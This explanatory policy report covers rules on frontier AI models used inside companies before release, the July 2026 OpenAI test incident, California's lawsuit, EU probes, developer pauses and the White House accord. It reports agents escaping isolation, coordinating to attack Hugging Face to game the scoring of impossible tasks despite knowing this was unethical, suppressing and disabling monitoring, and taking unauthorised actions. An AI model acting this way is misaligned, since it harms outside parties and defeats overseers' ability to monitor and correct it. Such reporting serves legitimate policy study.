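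Kwon and Casper find several gaps in these provisions. The law doesn't define "extensively", and the public report is not due until someone outside the company gets the model. Officials receive summaries without the underlying test results, so they can't check the summaries independently. A period of internal use as short as Mythos Preview's 42 days can also fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions but also requires developers to register. Officials will learn from registration which developers to question, but not which models those developers are using.

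The proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights. However, its main penalty is a ban on releasing models that do not comply, which would not affect a model that stays inside the company.

It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside the company. Its duties for general-purpose models depend on the model being placed on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. But the Act also covers AI systems (models combined with other software) that a company puts into service for its "own use", and one of its explanatory passages treats a model inside such a system as on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in regular internal use would be covered this way. Pistillo considers the question open.

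A second exemption applies to AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that it should not cover a model that helps build the company's next commercial product.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even if they never release it. They don't have to submit a detailed model report until market launch. That report must describe how they have used the model, including to develop other models. Until then, officials mostly have the developer's general safety framework, so they might not learn until launch that the developer had used the model for months to help build its successor.

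China's measures on generative AI exempt internal use altogether.

### The July 2026 incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a round of hacking tests with tens of thousands of AI agents. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release the next day, and others on an unreleased model. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

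OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had originally reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents then in contact with each other quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

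The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and did not examine earlier incidents in training or a later break-in to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could redact confidential information from their report, but they wrote that they had disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and concluded that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody ordered. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents.

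The attack happened during a test, so it only partly shows the risks of everyday internal use. But it shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release. It also complicates the case for longer testing, because more tests of hacking ability give agents more chances to escape if the tests are poorly secured. In similar incidents, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, and UK AISI's tests in late July led to unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The American review of GPT-5.6 could have prevented the attack only if officials had also examined how OpenAI ran its own tests, which the June order does not ask them to do.

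### California's lawsuit

A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described the experimental model as "released", although OpenAI was still testing it. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

California's public nuisance and unfair competition claims do not depend on whether OpenAI had released the models. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI chose a flawed environment for testing models it knew were dangerous.

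The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. NPR reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure counts OpenAI's own reports of lost control, which may include many cases that harmed nobody outside the company. The suit also raises a problem with internal use. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

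California is seeking $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order on testing could matter more to other developers than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. A judge would then set testing standards that SB 53 leaves to developers. No court has ruled on the claims.

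### The European research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists security, outside evaluation and monitoring among the subjects of those requests.

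In October, the European Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

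Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official agreed that the rules don't apply during the test, but said that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This interpretation would let the Commission act after an attack but would not clearly require a developer to secure its tests beforehand. Bloomberg's sources argued more broadly that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

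The release date of GPT-5.6 gives the Commission another possible argument. The exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced general availability on 9 July, and most of the agents joined the attack on 11 July. If the launch included Europe, one of the models involved was already on the European market. OpenAI could reply that the version in the test differed from the one on sale. The Commission's argument also would not apply to the unreleased model.

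### Should the rules begin earlier?

In some industries, regulators get information long before a product reaches the public. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and drug companies submit their trial plans to the FDA before testing begins. They argue that similar visibility matters for AI because developers' internal use of one model affects how fast they build the next one and what it can do.

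Developers have reasons to keep internal use secret. Details of how they divide their computing power could reveal research plans or push rivals to automate their own research faster. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or even a misbehaving model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. This would address much of the concern, provided the reviewers can keep the information secure. A developer could still be embarrassed if regulators dislike what they find, but reporting is partly meant to expose developers to that scrutiny.

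Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report test scores after each major internal update, and at least every 90 days. This need not cost much, because developers already run many of the same tests before release. A compulsory wait before internal use would be more expensive because it could delay both the model's release and the research that depends on it. At the hypothetical developer's cost of $20 million per week of delay, a one-day review like Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview would cost about $3 million if it delayed everything that followed by a day. A 30-day wait would cost about $86 million. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research, so some developers may accept a wait of more than a day.

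Deciding when internal use begins is hard. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, and more people used them over time, so any of several dates could count as the start. A developer that defines "extensive" use for itself has a reason to choose a late date. Staff may also keep changing a model and giving it new tools, so an assessment can become outdated even if no single change seems important.

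A rule could instead depend on what staff use the model for. Charnock and colleagues would cover models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core computing systems. Under such a rule, a developer could experiment freely with a new snapshot but would have to report before using it to help develop the next model. Disputes would remain over what counts as an experiment, but staff permissions and computer records would provide some evidence.

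Standards for secure testing don't have to depend on when internal use begins. A law could require isolation and live monitoring whenever a developer runs an agent with dangerous hacking ability, whether for a test or for ordinary work. Developers would still have to judge which models are dangerous enough, and early test results can be wrong. But OpenAI already knew in June that GPT-5.6 had high hacking ability, so such a rule could have applied to the July tests.

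## Developers' own delays and the White House accord

In the second half of 2026, developers adopted several delays that no law required, including Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research. Over the same months, developers asked the government to impose common limits on their rivals, and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

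### One review for everyone

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pressed for a single federal review that would cover all their rivals. The government had just limited the launch of GPT-5.6 and forced the suspension of Fable 5, while other companies kept selling their models.

Anthropic had published its own plan for such a review in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wanted compulsory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It also wanted an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. The rules would cover developers that train a model using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

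A company already under review has a commercial reason to want its rivals reviewed too, even if a common rule did nothing for safety. In the testing formula, delay costs the hypothetical developer $40 million a week when a close rival is free to launch, so a 30-day review after testing costs it about $171 million. If the rule also delays rivals and the weekly cost falls to $10 million, the same review costs about $43 million.

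This is why critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in November that rules for developers who can afford large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this concern, since a new company would face no direct costs until it was large, but it would then have to meet standards that its older competitors had helped to write.

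Some of Anthropic's requests would be odd for a company seeking protection. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants officials to be able to stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. He also opposes giving companies immunity from lawsuits for following the rules. The industry could still capture its regulator later, when an agency that depends on it for expertise decides what counts as a safe model.

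### The employees' letter

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for the ability to slow development later, but did not demand an immediate slowdown. The letter says that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

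OpenAI responded that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that some of its senior leaders had signed the letter.

An earlier letter shows why the employees asked for a mechanism. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused because, according to Lawfare, none could be confident the others would follow. Solving that problem would require a collective and verifiable pause, which developers still had no way to arrange in July 2026.

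### Two companies slow down

The first delays followed security failures. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). By 1 September, Anthropic had also paused some training because its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet set security standards before its members could return to their old jobs.

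Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune these pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

On 11 September news emerged that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the company was open to slowing down together with its rivals. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. Heavy use of Astra had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A developer in that position gives up less by postponing a large training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers instead.

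The next day, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

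Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 researchers could observe dangerous behaviour directly, so he believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

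His plan had three steps. Every frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, democratic governments and their developers would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would seek similar coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators as well, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

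President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also criticized Amodei's proposal, describing it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

How much an American slowdown would help China depends partly on how much Chinese developers learn from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from that work. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it.

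### What the six companies signed

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page accord has four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring. CNA reported that administration officials and the companies agreed in early December on dates for putting them in place.

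| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
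| Board committee | Oversee the team and the auditor | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord's controls apply during training, so they could catch problems that a review just before release would miss. If the controls work, they should reduce the risk of another incident like the one in July. But the accord contains no review window or speed limit, and the companies hire their own auditors. A company that misses a date it promised faces no legal penalty under the accord.

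The companies also did not get the binding common rule that OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted. The accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The accord may still help the signatories, because each can expect the other five to spend staff time on similar controls.

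Much of the accord required little change from developers that already had safety teams and outside testers. It could matter more for a company with weaker practices. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in 2025 without a system card. It now has to hire an outside auditor or visibly break its promise to the president.

### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The most widely reported measure was delaying the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the main reasons were to better protect the model's weights and to improve alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers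 intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the improvements are not good enough by January.

Smaller research projects continue in the meantime. Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that this work would make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models, and plans to move more than 100 others. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and is reviewing its training data and environments. The company has fixed more than 18,000 internal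 security problems.

Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse more reliably, which affects customers directly. It has given no end date and published no standard that its misuse filters must meet, so outsiders can't predict how long the pause will last. The immediate effect may be small, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

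Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. It is meant to give people time to study the model before it helps build the next one. Staff can still use the model for safety and security research once the company has judged it safe for internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them.

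Amodei wants Congress to make the wait compulsory for all frontier developers. It would last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. His proposed law would also require risk assessments before training and internal use, outside tests, embedded evaluators, and stricter safety standards for more capable models. States could set stricter rules in most areas.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before a model exceeds one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that developers' perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also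 doesn't capture improvements from having a model reason in steps. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Six weeks or three days?

Postponing a training run by six weeks delays dangerous AI by a different amount. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown, estimated that amount with a computer model in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. It compared when AI reaches certain abilities with and without a given delay. Its results are medians, so half of the simulated outcomes are larger and half smaller.

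In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model's median estimate that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The model assumes that other research and development continues, so the training delay does not hold up most of the work behind later systems. Lifland thinks the true postponement is slightly longer.

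In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
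| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | Up to about 5 months | Not given |

Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days, so the table's split between 60 and 90 days is approximate. His figures assume that, from January 2027, the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. A repeated wait delays progress more than postponing one training run does, because each new generation of AI starts helping with research later. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

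Neither estimate comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would help. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the 14-day wait is so inadequate that it leaves him almost speechless. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the most dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

These forecasts are uncertain, and the two sets of figures are not independent because they come from the same model. They measure only how long capabilities are delayed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive just three days later. The forecasts are better evidence against treating the delay as a substitute for a broader slowdown than against the delay itself.

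The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes a stricter version of the waiting period, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if its training ended perhaps nine months earlier. Researchers would then have to work with a clearly weaker model, which would address much of the reason a short wait achieves so little.

### Evaluators inside the companies

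Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

Some evidence for the delay comes from outside Amodei's essay. Anthropic had already told investors in a stock-market filing on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a model for more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before it made headlines.

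Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, could provide a better check. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic planned to give them desks, badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Because they can examine a model's training as well as the finished product, they could confirm a pause or find that staff had broken the 14-day rule.

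In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR employees had received this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

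thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but argues that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised. Even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect, which makes full access expensive and awkward.

METR researchers who reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This complicates Anthropic's story, because at that rate a company could take a six-week break and still progress faster over the year than it did before.

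### The antitrust problem

A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers, but a joint slowdown or pause could violate American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and suggested that the government issue waivers.

Plaintiffs had filed antitrust suits by late October over the companies' alleged coordination to pace development, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm thinks the accord could create similar antitrust risk because its signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards. An agreement on how to audit a model is easier to defend than one on when to release it, since common safety standards need not reduce competition. The law is less clear about an agreement that covers both audits and release timing.

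The suits may therefore discourage the most effective kind of voluntary delay. They also give developers another reason to want legislation, because waiting 60 days to comply with a law is not a conspiracy. Anthropic's November measures avoid most of this problem because they are unilateral. According to Tech Trenches, the company had said in June that it would slow down only if its rivals did the same, so the November measures were a change in its position.

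### Policy, incidents or commercial interest?

Developers gave the following reasons for their delays in 2026.

| When | Developer | What it delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Frontier training | Security failures and signs of dangerous hacking ability |
| By September | Anthropic | Some training and new product features | Unauthorised actions by its models |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Higher security and alignment standards |
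| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Weak detection of misuse |
| November | Anthropic | Use of new models in capabilities research | Time for people to study them |

Incidents best explain the pauses in August and September. The companies changed their plans within weeks of discovering the problems and moved staff to fix them, and Anthropic set conditions for returning to normal work. It is less clear whether the incidents also led to the November measures. Amodei said that no incident caused the training delay, but in his September essay he had used the July attack as one of two arguments for slowing down.

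Policy had a weaker and less direct influence. Trump opposed a slowdown, and the accord did not call for one, but the companies could expect tougher rules later. The November essay came as Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). A company that has already tried a 14-day wait is well placed to argue for a version of the rule it can accept. The Fable 5 suspension may also have taught Anthropic that delaying a model before launch is less damaging than withdrawing it afterwards.

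Commercial interest may explain what the companies chose to delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. It raised about $81 billion from the share sale. Its reputation for caution may also help it attract customers and staff. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay, so investors evidently did not regard a six-week training delay as a serious loss, though index funds were also due to buy the shares that day.

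Anthropic has accepted larger setbacks before. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably erased much of the company's several-month lead. Its November measures also carry some risk, because Google has not announced a similar slowdown and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google continues at that pace while Anthropic's releases remain on hold, Anthropic will lose more ground each week, and it alone will decide when its filters are good enough.
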